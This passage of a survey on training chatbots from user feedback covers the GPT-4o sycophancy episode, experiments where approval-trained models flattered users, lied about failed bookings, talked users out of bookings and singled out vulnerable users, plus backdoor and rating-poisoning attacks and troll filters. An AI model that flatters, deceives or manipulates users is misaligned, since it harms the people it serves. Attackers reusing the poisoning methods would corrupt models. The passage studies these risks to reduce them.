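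A third version first asked whether the reaction was a clear verdict on the result at all. It mistook 1.0% of recorded give-ups and polite complaints for success, compared with 15.8% for the second version. Four of its five runs did well for two weeks. But clear approval was rare, so the assistant learned from only about two attempts a day, and by day 60 these four had fallen to between 9 and 22. Kongsilp doesn't know why. (A larger model may not solve the problem of politeness either. The one he used to label training examples took about half of the polite complaints and sarcastic remarks for approval, although it had written them itself.)

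In the last experiment, the judge interpreted the reactions correctly, but the model still learned the wrong behaviour. The assistant now handled customer service for an airline and a shop, where success depended on database changes that the customer couldn't see. One customer asked the assistant to cancel all their flights and sincerely thanked it, although it had not done so. Of the attempts that the judge accepted, 80% were failures. Learning from reactions lowered the larger model's success rate on airline tasks from 25% to 2%, while learning from true results raised it from 28% to 35%. Even learning from true results did not improve the model overall, because most of the successful attempts were airline tasks and it got worse at other work.

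Across 97 of the two-week shopping runs, the final score tended to be lower when failures made up a larger share of the lessons (the Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings on a scale from −1 to 1, was −0.81). Kongsilp points out that this is partly circular, because a model that has collapsed produces mostly failures to learn from. The first night is better evidence because all the models were about equally good then. In seven of the 20 runs with a separate judge, the model learned from a failure that night, and six of those seven runs ended with a score of 3 or less. Only one of the other 13 ended below 28, and in that run the model never learned anything.

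This is a preprint by a single author, with three to five runs for most comparisons and no real users. Kongsilp chose how often his simulated shoppers would give up, so three collapses in five runs are weak evidence of how often it would happen in practice. The models were tiny by current standards, and in the shop they mainly learned to finish a purchase. He also measured whether they completed tasks, not whether they behaved safely. Still, a user's thanks can mislead a large model in the same way, and however well a model reads reactions, it can't learn from them what the user didn't know.

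### Which safety failures users can report

Users are best placed to report failures that they experience and can see. Anyone can recognise an insult. Some people will also flag harmless remarks, but a developer can have crowdworkers check the flags. Users can also tell when a chatbot wrongly refuses a harmless request, such as how to kill a process on a computer. Complaints about refusals need checking too, because people may complain just as much when the chatbot was right to refuse. These complaints may also be rare. Liu and colleagues found that refusals made up less than 3% of replies and were about as common before negative reactions as before positive ones.

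Confident falsehoods are harder to detect from users' reactions. A programmer can run a chatbot's code and report an error within a minute, but a user may not notice a wrong answer about a medicine and may even thank the chatbot for it. Kongsilp suggests looking at what people do later, such as returning a purchase or cancelling a booking. This could catch some mistakes, but a chatbot's developer rarely learns what happened after the user closed the window, and by then the harm may be done.

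A user may have reason to approve of a reply that harms someone else, such as the victim of a scam. To catch these failures, and falsehoods that users can't check, the developer needs a written safety standard or a judge, such as a doctor or fact-checker, who knows more than the user or represents other people's interests.

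## How training on user approval can make a chatbot less safe

Training on user ratings can make a chatbot worse even when every user rates in good faith, because people may prefer replies that are bad for them or for others. The best-known result is sycophancy.

Suppose a user plans to put all their savings into a friend's restaurant and asks the chatbot for its opinion. An honest reply explains how they could lose the money. A flattering reply praises their courage. The developer scores both replies from 0 to 1, once for users' approval and once for safety:

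| Reply | Approval | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Flattering | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Training needs a single score, so the developer gives approval a weight of w and safety the remaining weight, 1 − w. The honest reply then scores

0.6w + 0.9(1 − w) = 0.9 − 0.3w,

and the flattering reply scores

0.8w + 0.5(1 − w) = 0.5 + 0.3w.

The honest and flattering replies score equally when w is two thirds. Training favours the honest reply when w is lower and the flattering reply when w is higher. For example, the honest reply scores 0.75 to the flattering reply's 0.65 when w is 0.5, but 0.66 to 0.74 when w is 0.8.

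In general, the flattering reply gets the higher combined score when w exceeds s / (s + a), where s is the safety it loses and a is the approval it gains. Here s is 0.4 and a is 0.2. But the developer's safety score may not reflect the whole loss. A score based only on insults and dangerous instructions might give the flattering reply 0.85. Then s is only 0.05, and the flattering reply gets the higher combined score when w exceeds 0.2.

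A developer can also cross the threshold without deciding to care less about safety. If approval has a weight of three and safety a weight of two, w is 0.6 and training favors honesty. Adding another approval signal with a weight of two raises w to about 0.71, and training then favors flattery, even though the safety signal hasn't changed. Something like this may have happened at OpenAI in April 2025.

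### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model tried to please users in ways the company had not intended. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI acknowledged that this could be a safety problem, particularly for people's mental health.

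OpenAI trains such updates partly by reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score the model's replies for qualities such as correctness, safety and appeal to users. For this update, staff combined several changes that had looked beneficial individually, including better use of feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

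Before release, the update generally did well on OpenAI's fixed sets of test questions. The company also ran an A/B test, giving the update to a small group of users and comparing their ratings and behaviour with everyone else's. These users seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers who chat with each new model to get a feel for it said its behaviour felt slightly off.

OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, though staff also checked replies on subjects such as suicide. The company therefore had good metrics but misgivings from a few experts, and it relied on the metrics, which it later called the wrong decision.

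The A/B test could not have been an independent check on the training, because both relied on users' approval.

By Sunday 27 April, early use and user feedback had convinced staff that something was wrong. That night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The public therefore helped to expose the fault, and probably also helped to cause it. But the fault was discovered only after OpenAI had released the update on a service with 500 million weekly users, a figure from its first, shorter post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

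In that post, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It also planned to let more people test updates before release and give users more control over the chatbot's personality. In the longer post, it promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process and give more weight to expert testers' impressions. Most importantly, it said that problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could now block a release even if the A/B test looked good.

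### What is known about the cause

In an "early assessment", OpenAI said it believed that the changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had likely amplified the increase. It also said that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made sycophancy worse, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect.

This account is plausible and comes from the people best placed to know, but OpenAI didn't publish the evidence needed to confirm it. The posts don't give the weights of the reward signals or the rate of sycophantic replies before and after the update. They also don't include results from the obvious experiment, training the same update without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal. Users' ratings were probably one cause, but nobody outside the company can tell how much they contributed.

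They were probably not the only cause, because there were signs of trouble before the update. In March 2025, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who were having "incredible conversations" with ChatGPT, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* adds that the March version, which OpenAI restored after the rollback, also had sycophancy problems. The new reward signal cannot explain those problems, but OpenAI may already have been using ratings in some other way, since its first post describes them as a normal part of training.

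The accounts also disagree about whether staff warned of the model's sycophancy before its release. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. According to The Decoder, the team responsible for the model's tone found the new version too sycophantic and advised against releasing it, but management approved it because users in the A/B test came back more often. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* quotes a similar account from the New York Times, which interviewed more than 40 current and former employees.

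If these reports are right, removing the ratings from training would not have been enough, because a company that builds several versions of a chatbot and releases the one users return to most is still selecting for approval.

Lawsuits have since accused OpenAI of much more serious harm. By June 2026 it faced at least 18 related cases in a coordinated proceeding in California, and Florida had become the first state to sue it, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing*. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that eight more states sued on 14 October 2026. Reuters' *ChatGPT sued for 'fueling delusions'* (2026) describes a private case in which a man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT confirmed his belief that he was Jesus Christ during a manic episode that ended in a suicide attempt.

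These are allegations, and they don't establish what caused the chatbot's behaviour. Some of the conversations began long before the April update. The family of Alice Carrier, who died in July 2025, says she had been telling ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts since January 2024. If her family is right about how ChatGPT responded, the problem was not limited to four days in April.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026. It had presented the model's successor, GPT-5, as less sycophantic, according to the Italian magazine Digitalic's *Sycophancy*.

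### Training on approval alone

Five months before the update, researchers had tested what happens when a developer trains repeatedly on users' approval and nothing else. In terms of the restaurant example, they set w to 1. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, used simulated users and worked in rounds:

1. The chatbot replied to simulated users in situations drawn from a stock of about 130,000, which another language model had written.
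2. A language model playing the user rated each reply from 1 to 10.
3. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as if they had received a thumbs-up, and the worst-rated sixteenth as if they had received a thumbs-down.
4. They trained the chatbot to write more replies like the first group and fewer like the second, and began again with the new version.

They trained the chatbot with Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, which learns from separate good and bad examples. This suits button presses because a user normally rates one reply rather than comparing two. The rounds continued until the ratings stopped rising.

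The researchers chose four settings in which approval could mislead:

| Setting | Why users approved of bad replies | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | They wanted encouragement for a harmful habit | To encourage drug use, theft and violence |
| Booking a trip or event | They couldn't see that the booking had failed | To claim success, or to talk them out of booking |
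| Advice on trying something risky | Those who took the risk had a good experience at first | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | They liked agreement | To agree with even the most extreme views |

The starting model, Meta's Llama 3 8B, had been through safety training and at first behaved well almost everywhere, except in some conversations about risks. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training on user approval and became more extreme. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was thinking of taking medicine from work to sell. The trained model called this a clever plan and explained how to keep anyone from noticing. Three sizes of Google's Gemma 2, including one with 27 billion parameters, also became much more harmful after the same kind of training.

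The booking results resemble Kongsilp's, in which simulated customers thanked the assistant for work it hadn't done. But training on ratings also taught Williams and colleagues' chatbot to hide the failure.

### Harm to a small minority

In the main experiments, all the simulated users rewarded bad replies. This is unrealistic for therapy-style conversations, since many people with a drinking problem would be angry if a chatbot told them to have another drink. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy-style experiment with two kinds of user. Most were independent and rewarded good advice, while a minority were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot and rewarded encouragement. The chatbot could read a short profile of each user that included character traits.

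Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to pick them out and encourage their harmful habits, while still giving everyone else suitable advice.

An example with invented ratings shows why training would produce this result. Suppose 98% of users give good advice 0.8 and encouragement 0.3, while the other 2% give good advice 0.3 and encouragement 0.9:

| What the chatbot does | Average approval |
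|---|---|
| Encourages everyone | 0.312 |
| Gives everyone good advice | 0.790 |
| Encourages only the vulnerable users | 0.802 |

Treating the two groups differently gets the highest score, so training moves towards it. The gain is only 0.012, and a developer watching the average would see a slight improvement. On a service with 500 million weekly users, 2% would be 10 million people. (The researchers chose 2% for the experiment and did not estimate how many real users are vulnerable.)

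The chatbot learned to target vulnerable users even when their profiles didn't describe them as gullible. In one experiment, half the users were vulnerable, and the profiles differed only in favourite colour, which was red for vulnerable users and blue for the rest. The chatbot learned to give harmful replies to people who liked red and not to people who liked blue. In another version, vulnerable and independent users opened with the same messages, so the chatbot could tell them apart only by how they continued. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and in 20% of conversations with independent users, who had never rewarded such replies.

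The blog post *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, which has the same title as the paper, argues that the number of vulnerable users probably matters more than their share. Similarly, a model can talk about Paris even if less than 5% of its training data is about Paris. The researchers did not test their claim about users directly. If they are right, training on feedback from more people could make the problem worse. When 2% of rated conversations are with vulnerable users, a thousand conversations include 20 such examples and ten million include 200,000.

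Standard tests didn't reveal the problem. The chatbot that had learned from a group of users, 2% of them vulnerable, scored the same as the original model on two public tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language. None of the test questions seemed to come from a vulnerable person, so they did not trigger the harmful behaviour.

### Why safety data and AI judges were not enough

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent this by mixing examples of safe behaviour into the training. They used two public collections, which made up as much as 75% of the training data in some runs. The harm fell only a little, but the models did better on the standard tests, so a developer relying on those tests would have been more confident in a chatbot that was still harmful.

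The safety examples probably failed because they came from other conversations. They taught the model to behave well in general but did not lower the score of a harmful reply to a vulnerable user, which still earned the highest ratings.

The researchers also used a second language model, GPT-4o-mini, to judge conversations and remove harmful ones before training. This helped in some settings, but no version they tried worked best in every setting. The blog post gives two reasons for the failures.

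In the therapy-style and political conversations, the judge recognised most of the harmful replies, and by the end of training it rejected almost all of the therapy conversations. The chatbot still became harmful. In the conversations that passed the judge, some replies were slightly worse than others but got higher ratings. For example, "one drink won't hurt" might pass and get a higher rating than "call a friend instead". The chatbot apparently learned from these ratings to favour worse replies, and then gave replies much worse than any it had trained on.

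In the booking and risk conversations, the judge often missed the harm, even though the researchers had told it that users couldn't see failed bookings and that hiding errors was deceptive. It did catch the lies, so the chatbot stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The chatbot learned instead to put users off, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. This may be harder to discover than the lie. Users who were told they had a ticket will find out at the airport that they don't, but those who were persuaded to stay at home may never learn that the booking system was down.

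Reading the model's reasoning was not a reliable safeguard either. When the researchers had the model write out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

### Would real users have the same effect?

Critics can reasonably object that simulated users make this kind of training look too easy. A language model rated every conversation, probably more consistently than people would, whereas most real users never rate any. The booking system failed every time. Simulated users who took a risk had a good experience, so their later ratings never reflected regret. Real developers also combine approval with other reward signals, as OpenAI did.

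Williams and colleagues concede that parts of the set-up are unrealistic, but say they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge in plausible situations, not how often it does. Given the 2% result, they argue, a small minority of real users rewarding harmful replies would be enough to produce it. Some people surely do reward them, because they like having their opinions confirmed, can't see what the chatbot has done, or feel the bad effects only later. An experiment on real people would have been expensive and possibly unethical. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues, with real people and lower stakes, in which training on human ratings made models better at convincing people of wrong answers.

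This reply is convincing about what could happen but weaker on how likely it is, because a real chatbot would need both a reliable sign of who is vulnerable and enough ratings from those people to learn from. The simulation supplied plenty of both when 2% of its users were vulnerable. The GPT-4o update is better evidence that a live service can become dangerously agreeable, but no one has shown that it singled out vulnerable users.

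### Do people prefer flattering advice?

Honest users can cause sycophancy only if they like it. Researchers at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon tested whether people do. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reported two experiments with 1,604 participants in total. The version published in *Science* (2026) added a third experiment, bringing the total to 2,405.

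In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel taken from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum readers had judged that the people who posted these quarrels were in the wrong. Participants read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the remaining experiment, participants spent eight turns discussing a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had made either sycophantic or critical. The sycophantic chatbot endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models did.

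Afterwards, participants rated how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The table shows how the flattered participants' average ratings differed from those of the criticised participants:

| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, replies in a warm or neutral tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
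| Imagined quarrel, reply said to come from a person or an AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

A friendlier tone did not change these effects, and neither did telling participants that the reply came from an AI. In messages to the other person in the quarrel, 75% of participants who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery.

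Even so, participants rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher for quality, trusted the sycophantic model more, and were about 13% more likely to say they would come back to it with similar questions. These differences are modest, but training on approval favours whichever reply scores higher, so even a small advantage is enough to encourage sycophancy if nothing in the reward penalises it.

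Participants didn't seem to notice the flattery. Many called the sycophantic model fair or objective, perhaps because it seldom told them directly that they were right. Stanford (2026) gives the example of a user who had spent two years pretending to his girlfriend that he was unemployed. The model replied in polite, academic language that he seemed to have wanted to understand their relationship better.

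The experiments have important limits. All the participants were in the United States, and they reported their intentions straight after a single conversation. The researchers compared endorsement with disapproval and didn't include a neutral reply. They say people tended to read neutral replies as endorsement anyway. Some participants may simply have disliked being told off, and might have rated a tactful but honest reply as highly as the flattering one. Cheng and colleagues didn't train a model on these ratings. They showed that people's preferences could push training towards sycophancy, and they think this has likely happened already.

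They also measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done. On 2,000 of the Reddit posts where readers had blamed the writer, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average. On general requests for advice, people endorsed the user 39% of the time. The models' rate was 48 percentage points higher, if the published chart is read literally. The models also endorsed 47% of the harmful or dishonest acts in a collection of 6,560 statements.

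That 47% counts only replies that clearly took a side. The typical model did so for about 1,400 statements, so it explicitly endorsed roughly one in ten of all the statements in the collection. Shaoshuai Meng questioned the comparison with humans in a letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*. Cheng and colleagues agreed in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* that any single human baseline is imperfect, since people expect different amounts of agreement from an adviser and an assistant.

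The *Science* paper appeared in March 2026, but the models in it are older. They include GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3 family, so the rates may not apply to the newest chatbots.

### Reducing the harm

The simplest remedy is to give users' ratings less weight. In the restaurant example, the honest reply wins at any weight below two thirds. But the developer loses some useful information, since OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A weight that works for most users may also be too high for vulnerable ones. If one of the 2% from the earlier example rates the honest reply 0.3 and the flattering one 0.9, and the safety scores stay at 0.9 and 0.5, the honest reply wins only when the weight is below 0.4. A developer that set w at 0.5 would protect the restaurant investor but not this person.

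A developer could also ask for feedback later, when people have seen how the advice turned out. A week after the quarrel, someone who apologised may be glad of the honest advice. If approval of the honest reply rose to 0.7 and approval of the flattering one fell to 0.5, the honest reply would score higher at any weight. OpenAI has promised a similar change, giving more weight to long-term satisfaction, but it announced this without any test results.

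It matters how the developer measures long-term satisfaction. Return visits are easy to count, but The Decoder's report suggests that they helped get the sycophantic update released, and Cheng and colleagues' participants were more inclined to return to the model that flattered them. Asking people to reflect on the advice would be better, though fewer would answer, and some would misjudge the advice without knowing it. For example, a person who never apologised may not realise that an apology would have saved the friendship.

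Separate safety tests can help because they don't depend on what users liked. Cheng and colleagues suggest that regulators could require sycophancy tests before release. To catch harm to a minority of users, such tests would have to include conversations with people who seem lonely, gullible or unwell, and give the chatbot the kind of profile it would have of them. A reader commenting on the blog post by Williams and colleagues proposed running tests with each user's stored memory. The reply was that this would be affordable and would probably catch some, but not all, of the harmful behaviour.

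A failed test also has to be enough to stop a release. The developer should decide what counts as failure before it sees how popular the new version is, and give someone the authority to enforce that decision. In April 2025, OpenAI's expert testers noticed that something was wrong, but their doubts were not grounds for blocking the update.

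## Users who try to corrupt the chatbot, and methods for filtering them out

Unlike the people who rewarded flattery, trolls act in bad faith. The damage they can do depends on whether they affect a single reply or the chatbot's training.

If a troll talks a chatbot into writing a racist joke, the model's weights don't change, and staff who find the conversation may even use it to fix the fault. But if the troll presses thumbs-up and the developer trains on that rating, the joke becomes an example of a good reply, and the next version may tell similar jokes to people who never asked for one. This is called data poisoning. Someone testing the chatbot for faults could have the same conversation and press thumbs-down, so the rating may be the only difference between a useful fault report and a poisoned example.

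### Why a few hostile ratings can be enough

Twenty hostile ratings look harmless in a large collection. Among the 94,428 that BlenderBot 3's users supplied, they would make up about 0.02%.

A model learns about a rare subject mostly from the ratings on that subject, so a few trolls can distort what it learns. Suppose a developer has 50 ratings of a chatbot's correct warning about an uncommon medicine, 30 from honest users and 20 from trolls. If 24 of the honest users approve of the warning, it has 80% approval without the trolls. If all the trolls press thumbs-down, approval falls to 24 out of 50, or 48%, and most of the ratings are negative.

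Trolls also gain influence because other people rarely rate replies. At BlenderBot 3's rate of at most one rating for every twenty replies, it takes at least 600 replies to collect 30 honest ratings. Trolls can rate every reply they get, so they need only 20 replies to submit 20 ratings. A reward model applies some of what it learned from other subjects, which may protect the warning, but it could also apply what it learned from the trolls to other medicines.

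### What experiments with poisoned feedback found

*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023), an early experiment, gave the attacker a privileged position as one of the annotators a developer pays to write requests and pick the safer of two replies. The attacker tried to plant a backdoor, a secret word that makes the model obey harmful requests containing it, while the model behaves normally for everyone else.

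The researchers altered a public collection of human judgements and trained models from Meta's Llama 2 family on it. Poisoning 212 of the judgements (0.5%) cut the reward model's accuracy at recognising the safer reply from 75% to 44% when the secret word was present, and poisoning 4% cut it to about 30%. Without the word, the reward model was as accurate as before, even with 10% of its data poisoned, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the attack.

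The chatbot itself was harder to corrupt. The attacker had to poison about 5% of the judgements for the backdoor to survive the whole training process, because the reward model scores the replies in the second stage and the attacker no longer can. A smaller share was enough if the developer trained for longer on the same data or the attacker kept to one harmful topic.

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) studied a much weaker attacker, an ordinary user who can only write messages and rate the model's replies. They fine-tuned small open models on 2,000 ratings, 200 of them hostile and the rest from a public collection of ordinary feedback. They then tested the models on the attacker's subject by having them choose between a good and a bad answer and, in a separate test, write their own.

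| What the hostile ratings promoted | Bad answer chosen from two | Bad answer in the model's own words |
|---|---|---|
| A made-up animal | Rose from 5% to between 51% and 65% | No effect at this amount |
| False financial news | Rose from 34% to 81% | No effect at this amount |
| Insecure computer code | Rose to 53% | 60% |

Real users seldom offer a chatbot two answers to choose from, so the first column overstates the danger of planting false facts. When the models answered freely about the animal or the news, they went back to their original answers, even after as many as 2,000 hostile ratings. The researchers needed 5,000 hostile ratings out of 10,000 to get the false claim into 16% of free answers. Training with direct preference optimisation instead also seems to have weakened the attack. The researchers report 11% for choices and 5% for free answers with this method, although they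 describe the effects as comparable.

The code result is more worrying. The models could already write code that skipped a security check, and the ratings made them do it more often. Hillel and colleagues suggest that strengthening a model's existing behavior is easier than teaching it a new one. If so, safety may be easier to corrupt than factual knowledge, since a chatbot can usually already produce insults and dangerous advice and has only learned to withhold them. The attack barely changed scores on a general knowledge test.

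### Does a larger service dilute the attack?

Hillel and colleagues found little sign that honest ratings from a large user base would offset hostile ones. With 100 hostile ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found a similar result for documents planted in training data. An attacker needed roughly the same number of planted documents for models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, even though the larger models were trained on much more text. They found the same pattern in smaller experiments on fine-tuning.

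Whether this also holds for ratings determines whether a service gains any protection by growing. The 5% of ratings that Rando and Tramèr corrupted came to roughly 2,100. If the share matters, an attacker would need 50,000 corrupted ratings in a collection of a million, but if the number matters, 2,100 would still be enough. Rando and Tramèr kept their collection the same size throughout, so their result fits both possibilities.

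The ordinary ratings in *LLM Hypnosis* were also mostly about other things, so hardly anyone contradicted the attacker. The researchers think this is why adding more ordinary ratings didn't help. The attack would probably be weaker on a busy subject such as the stock market, where honest users would rate true answers as well, but it might not be weaker on the uncommon medicine.

Random labelling mistakes do much less harm than deliberate ones. In *SAFER* (2025), reversing up to 5% of a reward model's training labels at random made little difference. Reversing the same number of carefully chosen labels made the model much less accurate on safety but left its accuracy on ordinary chat mostly intact. Choosing those labels required access to the whole dataset and a way to analyse a reward model's internals, which members of the public don't have.

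### What the attacks assume, and whether any have happened

| Experiment | Who the attacker is | What the developer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr | A paid annotator | Let one person write the request and judge the replies, then reuse those requests in both stages of training |
| Hillel and colleagues | An ordinary user | Train directly on users' votes without filtering them |
| Souly and colleagues | Someone who can plant documents | Train on the documents without noticing them |
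| *SAFER* | Someone with access to the dataset | Train on the altered labels |

OpenAI meets the second assumption at least in part, since it trains on users' ratings. But according to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), the judgements in this kind of training come in practice from paid annotators in managed systems. If users' votes only affect which conversations those annotators see, 200 hostile votes may waste the annotators' time without changing what the model learns. Hillel and colleagues couldn't test commercial safeguards, but they contacted the major developers about the attack.

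There seems to be no published case of public ratings demonstrably corrupting a deployed chatbot. People often cite Tay, but outsiders can't tell how much of its output it had learned from users.

The best-documented attempts to corrupt a system with false feedback were against Gmail's spam filter. Elie Bursztein, who worked on Google's defences against abuse, reports in *Attacks against machine learning* (2018) that spammers made at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018 to mislead the filter by reporting huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam". He doesn't say how far they succeeded. He also describes people on 4chan, the message board whose users had provoked Tay, leaving thousands of one-star reviews to lower the ranking of CNN's app. The spammers stood to make money and the 4chan users apparently did it for fun, so a chatbot developer should expect organised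 false feedback, even though few attempts against chatbots are publicly documented.

### SafetyMix, a test for troll filters

When BlenderBot 3 launched, Ju and colleagues built a test called SafetyMix to find out whether a developer could learn from a mixture of helpers and trolls. They started with messages that crowdworkers had written and correctly labelled as safe or unsafe. Half were ordinary and half were hard to classify, such as insults without rude words. The researchers divided the messages among imaginary users, about ten each, and changed the labels to match each user's character.

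| User | Messages | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Helper | Ordinary | All correct |
| Troll | Ordinary | Reverses 80% |
| Master troll | Hard | Reverses 80% |
| Lazy troll | Ordinary | Picks 80% at random |
| Safe troll | Ordinary and hard | Calls everything safe |
| Unsafe troll | Ordinary and hard | Calls everything unsafe |
| Gaslight troll | Hard, and all unsafe | Calls everything safe |

In each test, half the users were helpers and half were trolls of one kind. With ordinary trolls, about 40% of all labels were wrong, which is a severe test. The safety classifier had 128 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The researchers trained it on 200 messages and tested it on 1,000 correctly labelled ones. They gave safe and unsafe messages equal weight in the error rate, so a classifier that labelled every message safe would have an error of 50%.

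Most of the filters look for labels that the rest of the data contradicts:

1. The program splits the training messages into several parts.
2. It sets one part aside, trains a classifier on the others, and has it predict the labels of the part set aside. It repeats this for every part.
3. It compares the predictions with the users' labels.
4. It removes or changes suspicious labels and trains the final classifier on the result.

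Some filters evaluate each message separately. Others evaluate the user, because someone who has mislabelled six out of ten messages has probably mislabelled others. A combined filter drops the least reliable users, then removes suspicious messages from everyone else. "Soft bootstrapping" keeps every message and trains the classifier on a blend of the user's label and the classifier's own current prediction.

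| Filter | Helpers only | Trolls | Lazy trolls | Safe trolls | Gaslight trolls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 31% | 16% | 21% | 21% |
| Reverse suspicious labels | 6% | 23% | 11% | 18% | 29% |
| Remove suspicious messages | 5% | 19% | 8% | 20% | 31% |
| Soft bootstrapping | 4% | 24% | 19% | 16% | 21% |
| Remove suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 13% | 20% | 38% |
| Remove suspicious users and messages | 5% | 12% | 8% | 10% | 28% |
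| Trust score | 4% | 15% | 9% | 17% | 30% |
| Perfect removal of wrong labels | 4% | 8% | 6% | 6% | 5% |

Ordinary trolls raised the error from 4% to 31%, and the combined filter brought it down to 12%. Even a perfect filter would leave the error at 8%, because the chatbot would have fewer messages to learn from.

Judging users did not help much by itself. Removing whole users left an error of 23%, compared with 19% from removing individual messages. These trolls labelled one message in five correctly, so removing them also discarded good labels. The gain came from combining evidence about users with evidence about individual messages.

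### Working out a trust score

The trust score combines the two kinds of evidence in a single number. Let y be 1 if the user called a message unsafe and 0 if the user called it safe, and let p be the classifier's estimate of the probability that it is unsafe. The trust in that label is

f = yp + (1 − y)(1 − p),

which is simply the probability that the classifier gives to the user's answer. If the user says "unsafe" and the classifier puts the probability of that at 0.6, f is 0.6.

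The program then averages the trust in the same user's other labels, which gives g, and calculates

score = αf + (1 − α)g,

where α sets how much the message itself counts compared with the user's record. It removes any message whose score falls below a threshold.

With equal weights (α = 0.5) and a threshold of 0.5, a label with a trust of 0.6 may or may not count, depending on the other labels from the user who gave it. If those average 0.2, the score is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 and the program drops the message. If they average 0.9, the score is 0.3 + 0.45 = 0.75 and the program keeps the same message. Raising α puts more weight on the message, and above 0.75 the program keeps the first user's label too.

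A user's good record can also keep a bad label from being filtered out. If a user whose other labels average 0.9 gives one with a trust of 0.2, the score is 0.55 and the label stays. That is reasonable when a helper makes a mistake or has information the classifier lacks, but it also helps a troll who behaves well most of the time.

Ju and colleagues then tried the idea on 527 messages from real conversations with BlenderBot 3, which crowdworkers had sorted into good and poor. Taking account of a user's other messages made the poor ones easier to find, which suggests that bad behaviour clusters by user in real use too. The experiment showed that the score could find people who write badly, but it didn't test whether the score could find people who rate dishonestly, because the users had not labelled these messages.

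### Why gaslight trolls defeated the filters

None of the six filters worked better against gaslight trolls than using no filter. Soft bootstrapping left the error at 21%, and the other five raised it to between 28% and 38%.

The filters rely on having some correctly labeled examples of each kind of message. Gaslight trolls send only hard, unsafe messages and label them all safe, while the helpers in these tests sent only ordinary messages. The training data therefore had no hard, unsafe messages with the correct label. The classifier learned from the trolls that such messages are safe, so its predictions matched the trolls' labels when it was used to check them.

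The trust score can penalize honest users. Suppose the classifier has learned to treat a veiled insult as harmless, giving it only a 0.1 probability of being unsafe. A troll who calls it safe earns a trust of 0.9, while a helper who correctly calls a similar message unsafe earns 0.1. Even if the helper's other labels average 0.8, the combined score is 0.45, and the program removes the correct label.

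Ju and colleagues' figures suggest that this happened on a large scale. The filters that judge single messages caught only 12% of the trolls' labels, and only 29% of the labels they flagged were the trolls'. With about 100 messages from each side, they would remove about 12 wrong labels and about 29 correct ones. Only about ten of the helpers' messages would have been unsafe, so losing even a few of those could do a lot of damage.

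But this can't be the whole explanation. In this test, the filter that removed whole users removed 63% of the trolls' labels and nobody else's, yet it still ended with the highest error. The researchers don't explain why. One possible reason is that trolls had also labelled some of the 24 further messages the researchers used to tune the filters and decide when to stop training.

Ju and colleagues call this kind of troll realistic. Someone who wants a chatbot to accept disguised abuse has no reason to mislabel remarks about the weather. A developer could ask trusted people to label a sample of hard messages, so that the classifier has some correct examples to compare with the trolls' labels. SafetyMix didn't test this.

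### Trolls whose labels are worth keeping

SafetyMix's filters also depend on having enough helpers. If most users are trolls who all lie in the same direction, the honest labels will look suspicious. *Learning to love diligent trolls* (Ilagan, 2023) proposes a way around this, borrowed from essay grading, where some graders are stricter than others. Several users rate each message, and a statistical model uses the overlapping ratings to estimate how each user behaves.

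A troll who always lies is as informative as a helper, once the developer knows to reverse the answers. Someone who answers at random isn't informative either way. The rates in Ilagan's experiments make this clear:

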